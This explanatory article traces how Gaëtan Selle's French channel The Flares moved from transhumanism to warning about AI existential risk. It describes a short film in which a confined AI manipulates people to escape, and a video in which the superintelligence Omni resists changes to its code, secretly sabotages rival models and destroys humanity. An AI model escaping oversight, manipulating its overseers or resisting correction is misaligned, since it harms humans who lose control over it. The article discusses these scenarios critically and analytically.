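# Gaëtan Selle and The Flares: from futurism and transhumanism to AI existential risk

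## What was The Flares about before AI risk became its main subject?

The Flares is a French-language YouTube channel and podcast about the future of humanity, produced by a French non-profit of the same name. Gaëtan Selle, a filmmaker, founded the project with Marc M. Durand. In *Expanding Francophone awareness of AI safety through The Flares*, a funding request from spring 2026, Selle put its age at "roughly eight years", which places the start around 2018. At the time of the request, the channel had nearly 80,000 subscribers and about 8 million views. Selle described its subject as futurism, the study and discussion of possible futures, and AI was one topic among several. He also described a recent turn towards AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

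Selle came to these subjects through film. At ten he saw *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humanity captive inside a simulation, and he began shooting short films with friends, according to IMDb's *Gaetan Selle*. He moved to London in 2014 and later to New Zealand and Australia, working in film throughout. He and Durand also founded the independent Enora Studio. IMDb describes The Flares as a group of storytellers associated with the studio who produce science fiction, articles, short stories, YouTube videos and podcasts.

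By 2026 Selle did nearly all the work on the YouTube channel, including research, scripts, interviews and editing, while the other co-founder ran the newsletter and the website. The channel's subjects are therefore fair evidence of what Selle thought worth showing, but much weaker evidence that he agreed with a given guest.

### Subjects and guests

For the first few years, the evidence consists of short descriptions of the channel rather than the videos themselves, so the formats are clearer than the opinions. The first dated list of subjects is from February 2023. *French 2d explainer videos on longtermism (english subtitles)* (Selle, 2023) names space, AI, sustainability and "X-risks", or existential risks, among others. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Selle was presenting a short animated series to readers of the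 Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and Selle belonged to its French association and to a local group in Sydney.

He also explained that there was much less material about the future in French than in English, so The Flares invited English-speaking experts onto the podcast and captioned the whole conversation. The three guests he named had all worked on catastrophic risk. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-term prospects, and Otto Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Danger from AI was therefore very probably among the channel's subjects three years before the 2026 turn, although the guests' fields do not establish what they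 discussed on the podcast.

The podcast series *Humain, Demain* ("Human, Tomorrow") had a strong strain of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and suffering. PodcastAI's directory page for *The Flares* lists four episodes from April and May 2025, late in the period before AI risk became the main subject. Two of them are about escaping death, and neither has AI in its title. On 19 April the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston discussed preserving the brain to "suspend" death. On 10 May Syd Lonreiro discussed cryonics, described in the episode's title as a "plan B" after death, in which bodies are stored at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

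The other two do. On 12 April Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur who writes about AI and transhumanism, talked for 100 minutes about the futures of artificial and human intelligence. On 26 April Sandberg returned to talk about the far future, superintelligence and the "post-scarcity" economy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and a post-scarcity economy is one with so many goods that hardly anyone goes without. Pairing the two in the title suggests that the episode presented AI at least partly as something that could bring abundance. The title doesn't show how much time Sandberg spent on abundance and how much on the risks.

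Another episode, on 17 May, was about cultured meat. Selle has said that he made one video essay and around ten podcast episodes in 2025, so those five weeks account for about half of the year's podcasts. Two of the five titles concern AI, which is a substantial share but far from enough to make The Flares a channel about AI risk.

The Flares also covered the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that the future can no longer be predicted. In an undated interview for the channel, the Belgian anthropologist Paul Jorion, who had already written a book on the coming of the singularity, discussed his next one, which proposes a common theory of human and machine intelligence. French-language writers differ a good deal over what the singularity amounts to, so covering it does not by itself make a channel optimistic. The artist Benoît Labourdette, in *The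 singularity*, describes a tipping point between 2030 and 2040 after which humans lose all power over the world. The article *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* instead criticizes believers for using scientific language to make their forecasts seem true.

### The 2022 post on abolishing suffering

Selle set out his own thinking at more length in his first post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case to abolish the biology of suffering as a longtermist action*, published on 21 May 2022. He wrote it after interviewing the British philosopher David Pearce for the podcast. According to the EA Forum's page on him, Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. In an interview with Singularity Weblog, Pearce once defined transhumanism as a "technical solution to an ethical problem". His 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes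 to end suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In the BLTC Research abstract, he calls the plan "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

In the post Selle called himself a longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. According to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the philosopher William MacAskill bases it on three claims: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better. Selle took this view as given and asked how to act on it. In his reading, longtermists usually proposed reducing existential risks, changing the trajectory of civilisation or locking in good values for a very long time. He argued that Pearce's project might count as any of these.

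The argument rests mainly on existential risk. Selle began by saying that technological progress keeps increasing the harm a small group can do. Someone with a sword can kill a handful of people, whereas someone with a pathogen engineered in a basement might kill billions. (He took this from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some future invention may make catastrophe the default outcome.) He supposed that people who want to kill as many others as possible are, at least on average, delusional or in psychological pain. His example was Andreas Lubitz, the German co-pilot with a history of major depression who flew an airliner into the French Alps in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. Mass surveillance might stop some people like him, but Selle thought it brought serious problems of its own and preferred to address the motive for killing.

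People tend to return to a fairly stable level of happiness after good and bad events, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Some people have a naturally high level, or "hyperthymic" temperament, and Selle wanted to bring everyone else closer to them. He conceded that hundreds of genes probably affect mood, but named a few candidates (SCN9A, FAAH, FAAH-OUT and COMT) and took the progress of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as a sign that editing such genes could become routine in embryos or living patients. If future generations escaped the worst mental suffering, a smaller percentage of them would want to end the world.

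Selle made two other arguments. The first was that editing the human germline, the DNA that parents pass on, would be a change of trajectory, because the edits can last for a very long time and happy descendants would have little reason to bring the old genes back. The second was that a civilisation could adopt the end of suffering as a value and keep it for thousands of years. Selle thought the world had already partly adopted it, since the World Health Organization's constitution defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being".

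The step from less misery to less risk is doubtful. Selle first said that the percentage of dangerous people would fall, then that causing extinction would be "unthinkable", which is a far stronger claim. If one person can kill billions, a much smaller number of would-be killers may still be too many. If 1,000 people try and each independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one is practically certain to succeed. With 100 people, the chance is still about 63%. It is also not obvious that a better mood would help with delusional people, whom Selle himself had included among the dangerous, or with people who kill out of conviction. Selle also questioned whether people would accept the change, whether it could come in time for the present "period of perils", and whether it would slide into eugenics. He called the idea "very likely deeply flawed".

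The commenters were more interested in what suffering is. One imagined that every sentient being was an algorithm that stored its suffering as a number in memory, and that each algorithm was then replaced with one that recorded half the number but was otherwise identical. Total suffering would halve, but nobody would behave differently. The commenter asked whether this would be a great thing for the world or "a meaningless change of units", and took the case to show that suffering is the wrong thing to minimise.

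A commenter in the thread replied that suffering may have a function. The commenter described suffering as a felt need to change something about one's present experience, with urgency as part of suffering itself, and said that people will act differently without it. The commenter mentioned pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not mind it, as a case where the word "suffering" no longer applies.

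This helps Selle in one respect, because his argument depends on behaviour changing. A would-be mass murderer who suffers half as much but acts exactly as before is just as dangerous. But if suffering also drives people to leave a bad situation or guard against a threat, removing it might weaken those motives too, and Selle gives no reason in the post to expect that only murderous motives would disappear. He did not address the objection in the thread, where his only comment thanks readers for the links and further reading.

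Pearce answered this in HedWeb's *Can Science Abolish Suffering?* (2013). He rejected constant euphoria, which he thinks incompatible with critical insight and social responsibility, in favour of "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would still feel worse when something went wrong, but even their lowest moods would be better than today's misery. He also warned on a philosophy forum that simply switching off pain through the SCN9A gene would be disastrous, because everyone would then have to lead a "cotton-wool existence". Selle's post lists the gene without this warning. Pearce (2026) still accepts that pain carries useful information, but denies that people have to hurt to receive it.

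Selle's plan to raise the baseline is close to this. It deals reasonably well with information, but urgency is harder. If a dip from wonderful to merely pleasant is urgent enough to make someone act, it may still be suffering by the commenter's definition. If it isn't urgent enough, people will behave differently after all.

Selle's May 2022 post doesn't mention AI. The invention he pictured killing billions was a pathogen. In the comments, a reader recommended an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. The reader argued that machine intelligence will almost certainly replace biological life in the long run, so AI safety would probably do far more for the long-term future than biotechnology against suffering.

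### How far the label "techno-optimist" fits

Some of this material was techno-optimist, if that means the belief that new technology will on the whole solve humanity's problems. Selle thought gene editing might one day end the worst mental suffering, and he spent an hour of the podcast on cryonics and another on brain preservation. In an undated profile on Manifund, the platform where he posted his 2026 funding request, he wrote that the channel's goal was to raise awareness of "longtermism, existential risks and existential hopes". Existential hopes are chances of a far better future.

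The same phrase also includes the risks, though, and Selle discussed them in the 2022 post from his first argument onwards, which began with the premise that progress puts more destructive power into fewer hands. He presented gene editing as a remedy for a danger that technology had made worse, but he worried about the remedy too. He seems to have had high hopes for technology but much less confidence in how people would use it. "Transhumanist longtermist" would be a clumsier but more accurate label for 2022. The channel may have been more carefree between 2018 and 2021, but the descriptions of those years have too little detail to establish this.

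## How and when did AI risk move to the centre?

AI risk became the main subject of The Flares between mid-2025 and early 2026. Selle had been interested in it since at least 2023, when he shot a short film about a superintelligent AI. He used the phrase "recent editorial pivot" in the spring 2026 funding request, after the change, when he was asking people to pay for videos about AI safety. His earlier posts are therefore better evidence of what he thought at each stage.

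### The longtermism series, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021 Selle won funding for three animated videos on longtermism from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Gaetan Selle videos about longtermism*, the contract was worth $50,000, and the funding was for outreach projects to expand the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. Selle said in *French 2d explainer videos on longtermism (english subtitles)* that the outreach was meant for major languages other than English.

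He produced the series and wrote the scripts, working with an animator, a voice-over artist, and a sound designer who also composed the music. The three episodes took about a year and cost the funder nearly $17,000 each. His scripts should show his own opinions better than a podcast in which a guest does most of the talking. But neither he nor Open Philanthropy described the individual episodes when they announced the project, and we can't tell how much they covered AI from the topic alone, since a video on longtermism could be entirely about extinction from AI or could explain why future people matter without mentioning AI.

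The best clue from the time is Selle's EA Forum post of May 2022 on abolishing suffering, which he wrote about five months into the work. The post doesn't mention AI, but this is weak evidence about his views on AI risk, since he may have left it out simply because it didn't help his argument. Selle proposed to remove the wish to kill, so he needed a danger that depends on that wish, such as an engineered pathogen. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, fits badly because it could cause a catastrophe even if everyone involved was cheerful and well-meaning.

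On the other hand, someone who already thought AI was the largest threat to the long-term future would probably have noticed that the proposal did little to address it. Selle's post listed several of the proposal's weaknesses, but not this one. The omission suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI was not yet his main concern.

When he announced the finished series in February 2023, he listed AI separately among the channel's subjects but did not present it as more important than the others.

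### *Escape Experiment*

Selle's first known work devoted to the danger from AI was *Escape Experiment*, a French short film he shot in 2023 on a crowdfunded budget of about $3,000. In the film, an AI with growing abilities tries to escape onto the web in the middle of the night. The programmer who created her wants to keep her confined, and a janitor happens to be in the building at the wrong time.

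The film draws on the AI-box experiment of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In this role-play, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. The "AI" tries to persuade the gatekeeper to let it out, using only a text conversation. The exercise is a reply to the idea that people could make a dangerous AI safe by isolating it from the world. People would still have to communicate with the AI to get any use out of it, and it could persuade or deceive them.

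Selle later explained his choices when he presented the film on the EA Forum, on 10 November 2024 according to his profile there. He thought that most discussion of AI risk dealt with theoretical models and technical solutions, and that a story could reach people emotionally. He wanted the risks to look authentic and the film to be entertaining, so he added humour and took some liberties to make the plot work at that length. He wrote that it was hard to invent a believable way for a superintelligence to outwit its gatekeeper, and that some viewers might find the result far-fetched and others too tame. He asked whether the film depicted the risks accurately, but nobody commented on the post.

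He also admitted that the scenario "may feel dated to some". He didn't say why, but by late 2024 companies had already connected their chatbots to the web and released them to the public, so a story about one programmer guarding a sealed machine no longer resembled how the industry worked. Selle defended the premise because he thought it still showed how an AI might exploit human weakness and manipulate people, which it could do whether or not it was sealed off.

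The film is fairly strong evidence that Selle took AI risk seriously by 2023, since even a low-budget short takes considerable effort to make and he described this one as an independent production. It is weaker evidence about The Flares, because in the same post he said he made low-budget films "as well as running a French YouTube channel/podcast on Futurism". He also said that he had wanted to combine effective altruism with his filmmaking since discovering it, and that his dream was to make a feature film on a subject central to the movement. He noted that risk from superintelligence was among the movement's most pressing concerns. AI risk seems to have become a main subject of his fiction before it became the main subject of the channel.

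### The older subjects in 2025

The channel covered AI in this period, but often in the older, futurist way. Around the turn of 2025, Jorion's blog listed a Flares episode in which he discussed whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were on the way to the singularity. That question is about where the technology is heading, which may or may not be frightening.

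The April and May 2025 episodes in PodcastAI's directory make it hard to date the pivot any earlier. Five months after presenting a film about an AI breaking loose, Selle was giving as many episodes to escaping death as to AI. He probably would not have chosen this mix if he had already decided to devote the channel to AI risk, unless he had booked the guests long before.

There is no dated evidence for the rest of 2025 after 17 May. About half of that year's podcast episodes are unaccounted for, and in the funding request Selle doesn't give the subject of the year's only video essay. He could therefore have begun to turn towards AI that summer or autumn.

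### The grant and the fellowship

One such sign, by mid-January 2026, is a place on the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make videos and other content about AI safety. In September 2025, one of its two founders was becoming convinced that the field needed a programme for content creators, and then started one with Austin Chen, according to that founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026). More than 150 people applied, and 11 took part between January and March 2026.

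Vin Sixsmith was raising money to attend the programme when he wrote *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship* (2026), which describes eight weeks of full-time work with mentoring and regular feedback. Selle commented there in mid-January, before the programme began. He said that he was in the same cohort and recommended a donation to anyone who thought communication was a "key bottleneck" in AI safety. Since the founders had not yet set up the programme in September, Selle must have applied between the autumn and mid-January. The pivot cannot be dated more precisely than this, but by then he was willing to spend two months in another country making material about AI safety.

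The other sign is a grant that The Flares received in January from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. According to Selle, it was worth $6,000 over six months and paid for about one day of work a week, or roughly $230 a day. Crowdfunding and YouTube revenue had brought in only about $500 over the previous twelve months.

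Between the start of 2026 and the funding request, Selle made five video essays and five podcast episodes, nearly as many items as in all of 2025. Assuming this took three or four months, he made essays at 15 to 20 times the earlier rate of one a year, and podcast episodes at one and a half to two times their earlier rate.

The growth was therefore mostly in essays. This changed the kind of channel The Flares was, because a larger share of its material was now in Selle's own voice. In his request, Selle also names a different sort of guest from the three he had mentioned in 2023. Sandberg and Armstrong were academics with a wide range of interests, including AI. Of the newer names, Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the danger from superintelligence. Max Winga works for ControlAI, a campaign group, and David Krueger is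 an AI researcher whom Selle lists under Evitable.

The fellowship may have influenced the videos' calls to action as well as their number. Its founder wanted participants to work out how their videos would bring about change and to choose calls to action accordingly. Sixsmith noted that ControlAI was one of the programme's partners, and Selle interviewed a member of ControlAI's staff. In his request, Selle presented his own call to action, which sends worried viewers to the campaign group Pause IA. He doesn't say whether he had planned this before going to San Francisco.

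One of the new essays, about a graph by the research group METR that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reached about 104,000 views. The founder's account includes it among examples of the fellows' work. Selle said the channel also "resumed growth", gaining nearly 2,000 subscribers in two or three months, about 2.5% of its audience. He attributed this to the higher output. He may be right, but the subject had changed at the same time, and a few months of figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

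### The request for $60,000

Selle asked for $60,000 to work on The Flares full-time for twelve months, the same rate as the Future of Life Institute's grant of $6,000 for one day a week over six months. Most of the money would be his pay, and the rest would cover things such as software, subtitles and graphics. He promised at least two video essays a month, plus podcast episodes, and said he would also be free to try a documentary or more short films.

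A year of support was a plausible request. Another member of the cohort, Mateus De Sousa, received money from the Future of Life Institute to continue full-time for a year after the fellowship, and according to the founder, 60% of the fellows received further funding or contracts.

It is unclear whether Selle got the money. Donors on Manifund only pledge money, and the platform returns it if a project misses its minimum or isn't approved. In Manifund's *French/Australian filmmaker and video producer raising awareness on the risks of AI*, a profile written after the fellowship, Selle doesn't mention a year of full-time work. He names only two backers there, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, and he had already named both in the request.

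AI risk remained a subject of Selle's work after the fellowship. On 7 June 2026 JulienG (2026), in *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, criticised a Flares video that YouTube had recommended to him, about a superintelligence that sabotages its rivals. In 2024 Selle had dreamed of making a feature film on any of the topics central to effective altruism. In the profile, he says he is developing his first feature, about a superintelligent AI, and looking for funders and producers.

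### Why the change came when it did

Selle gives no reason for the pivot in his request, and he doesn't say in any of his dated posts that he changed his mind about AI. He comes closest when he writes that public understanding of increasingly powerful systems "may be especially urgent" now. He was explaining what would be lost if the project went unfunded, so the remark is an argument for funding him in 2026 and only indirect evidence of why he had turned to the subject.

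He may have changed his beliefs. In 2022 his main example of a catastrophe was a pathogen, and by 2026 he was looking for a year's pay to warn people about AI. But he had made a film about the danger of AI in 2023, so he can't have been a techno-optimist who first discovered it in 2025 or 2026. His view of how likely a disaster was, or how soon it would come, may have changed later. He gives no probability or date in any of the posts, so there is no way to measure such a shift.

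A change of emphasis within longtermism fits more of the evidence. In 2022 Selle already counted reducing existential risks among the main things a longtermist could do, and someone with that view can move from pathogens to AI without giving up any earlier belief. His two Manifund profiles support this reading. The one with the phrase about existential hopes, *Gaëtan Selle*, is probably older, because it mentions neither the fellowship nor the grant. It doesn't mention AI either. The one he wrote after the fellowship has a headline about the risks of AI, but the text below still includes futurism and longtermism. Comparing them is useful because he wrote both for the same platform, and elsewhere he tended to adapt his self-description to the audience, emphasising science fiction on IMDb and longtermism on the EA Forum.

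This explanation does not account for why the emphasis moved when it did. Selle was a longtermist by May 2022 at the latest, but he was still recording episodes on cryonics three years later.

Funding explains the pace of Selle's output more convincingly than his choice of subject. He attributes the low output of 2025 to a lack of time and the higher output of 2026 to the grant and the fellowship. But he shot *Escape Experiment* on $3,000 of crowdfunding, so he hadn't needed a grant from an AI safety organisation to become interested. He also had to apply for the fellowship, so he had chosen the subject, at least for those two months, before the support arrived. And $6,000 is a small inducement, especially for someone who had once received more than eight times as much to make videos about longtermism.

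Still, the prospect of money can influence a choice before any arrives. Open Philanthropy was paying for outreach about the long-term future in 2021, and Selle made videos about longtermism. By the winter of 2025 there was a new programme for AI safety content creators, and Selle joined it. A filmmaker who cared about several subjects and had very little time for any of them might reasonably have picked the one that somebody would pay for. He could still have sincerely believed that it was also the most important.

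Selle's request for $60,000 gives some reason to doubt that funding fully explains the shift to AI risk. He wrote that without the money he would probably go back to working part-time, and that the channel would publish less and grow more slowly, but he did not say that he would return to the old mix of subjects. He saw the main loss as a missed chance to expand serious communication about AI safety in French.

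## What does the channel now tell viewers about AI, and does the case hold up?

The Flares now warns viewers that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and it asks those who are worried to contact their elected officials. For the warning to be right, AI systems would have to become capable enough to overpower people and have goals that gave them a reason to. One of the channel's videos is about a measure of capability, and another is about goals.

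### The METR graph

The video on capability is the essay about the METR graph, which was still gaining views when Selle asked for funding in spring 2026.

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same kind of work. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail at those that take days. METR estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time, and calls this the model's "time horizon". The graph plots each model's time horizon against its release date.

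METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, at about 50 minutes. This means the model has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 50 minutes, though the model itself may need much more or much less time. An even chance is a low standard for most jobs, and when METR required success 80% of the time, the horizon fell to about 15 minutes.

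The trend has attracted more attention than any single measurement. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A 40-hour working week is 48 times as long as 50 minutes, or between five and six doublings. At that pace, a model would reach a week-long horizon in about 39 months, around May 2028. METR also noted that the recent doubling time looked shorter, at about four months, which would bring the date forward to around the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fitted the faster pace. METR first estimated its horizon at nearly five hours, although the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than twenty. Models have improved a great deal since then.

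The graph is good evidence that AI systems are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks without help. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the tasks are tidy and have a clear test of success, unlike running a power grid or deceiving a government. It also doesn't show what an AI would do with its abilities, since a model with a horizon of a year could be entirely obedient.

### The guests

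In the funding request, Selle cites his interviews with Malo Bourgon, David Krueger and Max Winga as evidence of his access to leading figures in the field, but doesn't report what he or they said. Their other work suggests why he invited them. In May 2026 Bourgon was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), which also covered why superintelligence would concentrate so much power in whoever controlled it. Winga hosts ControlAI's podcast (2025). One of its first episodes is about avoiding extinction, and in another a former OpenAI researcher warns that companies will lose control of AI.

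All three have spent years arguing that the danger is serious. Selle mentions "others" without naming them, so he may have had sceptics on too. But a viewer who heard only these three would need to look elsewhere for the objections.

### Omni and Valia

The video on goals is about a superintelligence named Omni. This account of its argument comes from JulienG, who criticised it on LinuxFr, a French site for users of free software. He doesn't give the video's title or date. YouTube recommended it to him, but YouTube also recommends old videos, so it may predate the channel's turn to AI safety. JulienG thought it carefully written and "very well made", so he is a fairly generous critic, but he may have left out some of the video's answers.

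The argument starts with training. According to JulienG, the video opens by explaining that Omni has no will of its own in the human sense. Its behaviour comes from a mechanism that selects priorities. Developers reward a model for some results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, without anyone writing the goal into the machine. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the same point on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger without knowing whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous.

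An AI can therefore learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper co-written by Krueger, one of Selle's guests, gives a simple example. The researchers trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and its training scores couldn't reveal this because going right had always led to the coin.

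In the video, the unintended goal is "Valia", which JulienG describes as a kind of digital happiness that could be permanent, though people don't know what it consists of. Omni grows and spreads everywhere to pursue it. People retire the older models because they are less efficient, and Omni quietly sabotages current and future competitors. It prevents anyone from changing its code, since a change might make it lose this goal, and it designs its own successors. At some point humanity is destroyed, and much later Omni spreads to the stars.

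Wanting Valia does not by itself explain sabotaging competitors. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the argument developed by Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that almost any goal gives reasons to seek survival and resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi and one that looks for a cure for cancer have unrelated final goals, but both will get further if they stay switched on and have more computers. People who might switch them off are obstacles to both, as are rivals that need the same computers, so either machine could have a reason to act against them without hating anyone.

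JulienG says the video never mentions this argument and thinks it should have, "because that is where the game is played". He didn't know the argument's name until an AI suggested it while he was revising his essay. He then treats the argument as the best defence of the video and tries to answer it.

### One AI or many

JulienG's main complaint is that the video assumes only one AI will matter. Several companies are building such systems, and he expects people to make smaller versions for millions of robots, each with its own experience and eventually its own picture of the world. The robots might cooperate or compete, and nobody could count on them to act as one.

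Instrumental convergence is a partial answer, because it gives Omni a reason to remove its rivals. But to sabotage every competitor unnoticed, Omni would need to be far ahead of all of them, and the companies would have to miss repeated failures in their most expensive projects. If three systems were similarly strong, each would have the same reason to attack the others and to expect an attack. They might fight, expose one another to their makers, or reach an agreement. The video has one system win early and in secret, but that is only one possibility, so JulienG is right that it needs an argument.

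JulienG is less convincing if he means that many AIs would be safer than one. Several misaligned systems could fight over resources that people need, or divide them up without leaving people a share. European powers competed for colonies in Africa, and their competition did not protect Africans. JulienG partly accepts this, writing that a world of many AIs would not be painless and that the effects could be devastating as well as beneficial. His objection weakens the video's plot much more than its warning.

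JulienG also finds a contradiction in Omni's plans. Omni refuses any change to its code in order to keep its goal, yet it builds successors, and he argues that rewriting itself means altering that goal. A successor might even lie to it. But Omni could try to improve its abilities while leaving its goal alone, just as a person can learn to drive without changing religion, so the plan isn't strictly contradictory. In practice, Omni would have to make sure that a more capable machine shared its goal, and people are worried about AI because they don't know how to do that. Nobody knows whether Omni could. If it couldn't, it would have a good reason not to build anything smarter than itself, and the rapid climb to overwhelming power would be less likely. If it could, JulienG's objection would no longer apply.

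### Cables, chips and a habitable planet

JulienG also accuses the video of "laziness" for treating AI as though it had no physical existence. A person can go weeks without talking to anyone and remain the same person, but a machine that controls equipment all over the world needs constant connections and loses part of itself if someone cuts the network. To survive power failures and natural disasters, it also has to keep either copies of itself, which then have to agree, or far more computing power than it normally needs.

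Keeping copies of a system in agreement is a well-known problem in computing. Suppose that Omni runs in Paris and Tokyo, the link between them breaks, and a factory needs instructions. The Paris copy can wait until the link returns and leave the factory idle, or it can decide alone and risk contradicting Tokyo. According to the CAP theorem, no system can guarantee, while its network is split, both that every part will respond and that all the responses will be consistent. In a worse case, which engineers call "split-brain", each half acts as if it were the one in charge.

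JulienG concedes that this is a compromise rather than an impossibility. Banks and cloud companies accept it every day, and a superintelligence presumably could too. He thinks the weakness remains, because dividing itself is riskiest for an agent that must survive no matter what.

How much this matters depends on what Valia is. Copies that lose contact still work toward the same aim if each wants Valia to exist somewhere in the world. But if each copy wants to experience Valia itself, they compete from the moment they separate, and a backup that restarts by accident is a threat. JulienG's comparison with happiness suggests the second kind of goal. If so, his objection is stronger than he makes it, since even a single successful AI would face rivals as soon as it copied itself.

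An AI would depend on Earth as well as the network, because Earth is milder for computers than space, where they would have to withstand radiation and extreme cold. JulienG infers that an AI would need to look after the planet, including its water and carbon cycles. Even if it valued only itself, it would gain nothing from a ruined climate. If it wanted to expand, it would do better to leave, because energy, cooling and room for computers are all limited on Earth. He admits that cooling is harder in space and still largely unsolved, but he thinks the limits there are looser in the long run. He compares the machine to a teenager who wants a flat of its own and some peace, and suggests it would leave humanity in a quiet corner. He calls this speculation.

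The inference from a habitable planet to surviving humans is weak. Data centres don't need farmland or breathable air. An AI that wanted to expand would have to build its first rockets and factories from materials on Earth, and it wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space. It would also have a reason to interfere with people, because they might otherwise build a second superintelligence.

JulienG writes that humanity would count for a tiny part of the machine's reasoning, and that the machine's need for computing resources is not aligned with ours. He finds this reassuring, but it is close to the video's own point. A machine could harm people without being hostile to them, just as a company that builds a dam can flood a village it has nothing against.

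The same problem affects his reply to the video's image of humans clearing their own forest before they conquer others. He cites the archaeologist Stéphen Rostain, who argues that people partly shaped the supposedly untouched Amazon, and concludes that intelligent agents transform their surroundings more than they turn them into desert. But a transformed habitat may be little better than a desert for the animals that lived there before.

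As long as people run the power stations and make the chips, an AI that wiped out humanity would soon destroy itself too, so it would have to wait until robots could do this work before acting openly. The delay gives people time to notice that something is wrong, but they may not use it well, because by then they may depend on the AI as much as it depends on them. JulienG imagines people handing AI more and more political and industrial control because both sides benefit. This would require no sabotage, and it seems more plausible than the scenario in the video.

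He also argues, drawing on the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a system like today's might do physics beyond human understanding and still fail with everyday objects. He adds that it could never model the whole planet, so it would make mistakes and know that it did. This is a good reason to doubt that Omni's plan would go smoothly. But Omni would only have to be better than its opponents, and human conquerors have succeeded with very poor information.

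### Would it have one goal?

JulienG says that perhaps his most formal disagreement with the video is about Valia itself. He accepts that capable systems will try to preserve themselves and gather resources. But he denies that extermination follows, because the argument also requires an unlimited, unchanging goal, and he has never seen anyone show that an AI would have one.

A limited goal, he says, is one that a machine can reach and then stop. Suppose an AI's only aim is to keep one office at 20 degrees. If a 99% chance of success is enough, it needs only a decent heater and a spare. If it must make the chance as high as possible, it can always improve its odds, first with a generator, then with a second one, then with some control over whoever might unplug them. Each gain is smaller than the last but never zero. Whether the AI stops therefore depends on whether it accepts "good enough",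 which a modest-sounding aim doesn't guarantee. Valia isn't a limited goal anyway, since Omni aims to have it permanently and can never finish protecting it. The video's argument requires an unlimited goal, but the video only assumes that Omni has one.

The point about stability is stronger. Developers train a model rather than program it, and JulienG thinks this produces a messy mix of preferences that shifts with each new version, with no identifiable single value. The systems that companies sell also combine a language model with other software, so he doesn't see where a single will could reside in them. The coin-seeking AI partly supports him. Training gave it a habit that fitted its past rewards, and calling that habit a plan for the whole world would be a stretch.

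He gives humans as an example of a tangle of preferences, since they are torn between hunger, sleep and amusement but still try to survive and gather resources. But humans are a poor example for his conclusion. They have no single fixed goal, and their preferences change from one generation to the next, yet they have driven many other species to extinction while pursuing food, land, money and comfort. Most of them meant those species no harm. A tangle of preferences can be as dangerous as Valia if nearly all of the preferences are easier to satisfy with more resources and hardly any concern the creatures in the way.

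The tangle of preferences may well include some concern for people, because developers train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. That concern might be too weak to restrain a superintelligence, or it might be a distorted version of what the developers wanted, but it might also be enough. Omni has no such concern, because the story gives it a single alien desire. That choice is the most important assumption in the video. Instrumental convergence can't support it, since that argument is about what an AI would do to achieve its goals, not which goals training produces.

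JulienG concludes that a single AI makes a good story but a very poor prediction. He is right about the prediction, because each element of the plot, including the early lead, the secret sabotage and the single permanent desire, makes the whole less likely. But a warning about extinction requires only that AI systems can outcompete people, can eventually run the physical economy without them, and care too little about them. JulienG shows that the second condition would take time and that the third is unproven, but he doesn't show that either is unlikely, and he agrees that nobody knows where AI is heading.

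### From worry to action

Selle ends this argument by sending viewers to the Pause IA website, which has tools for contacting elected officials in France. He wants to turn concern into "concrete democratic action" and to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable. In the long term, he wants concern about advanced AI to become mainstream in the French-speaking world.

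Someone who finds the danger plausible but unproven can reasonably want a pause, because it would give researchers time to find out what goals training produces. A pause would help whether the danger came from one AI or many, so the case for it doesn't depend on the part of the video that JulienG attacks most. The weak point is that French politicians have no direct power over American and Chinese companies. Selle answers that Europe plays a major role in regulating AI, so informed opinion in French could matter elsewhere. That is true of rules for products sold in Europe, but halting development abroad would need an agreement between governments. Selle doesn't report how many viewers have written to anyone.

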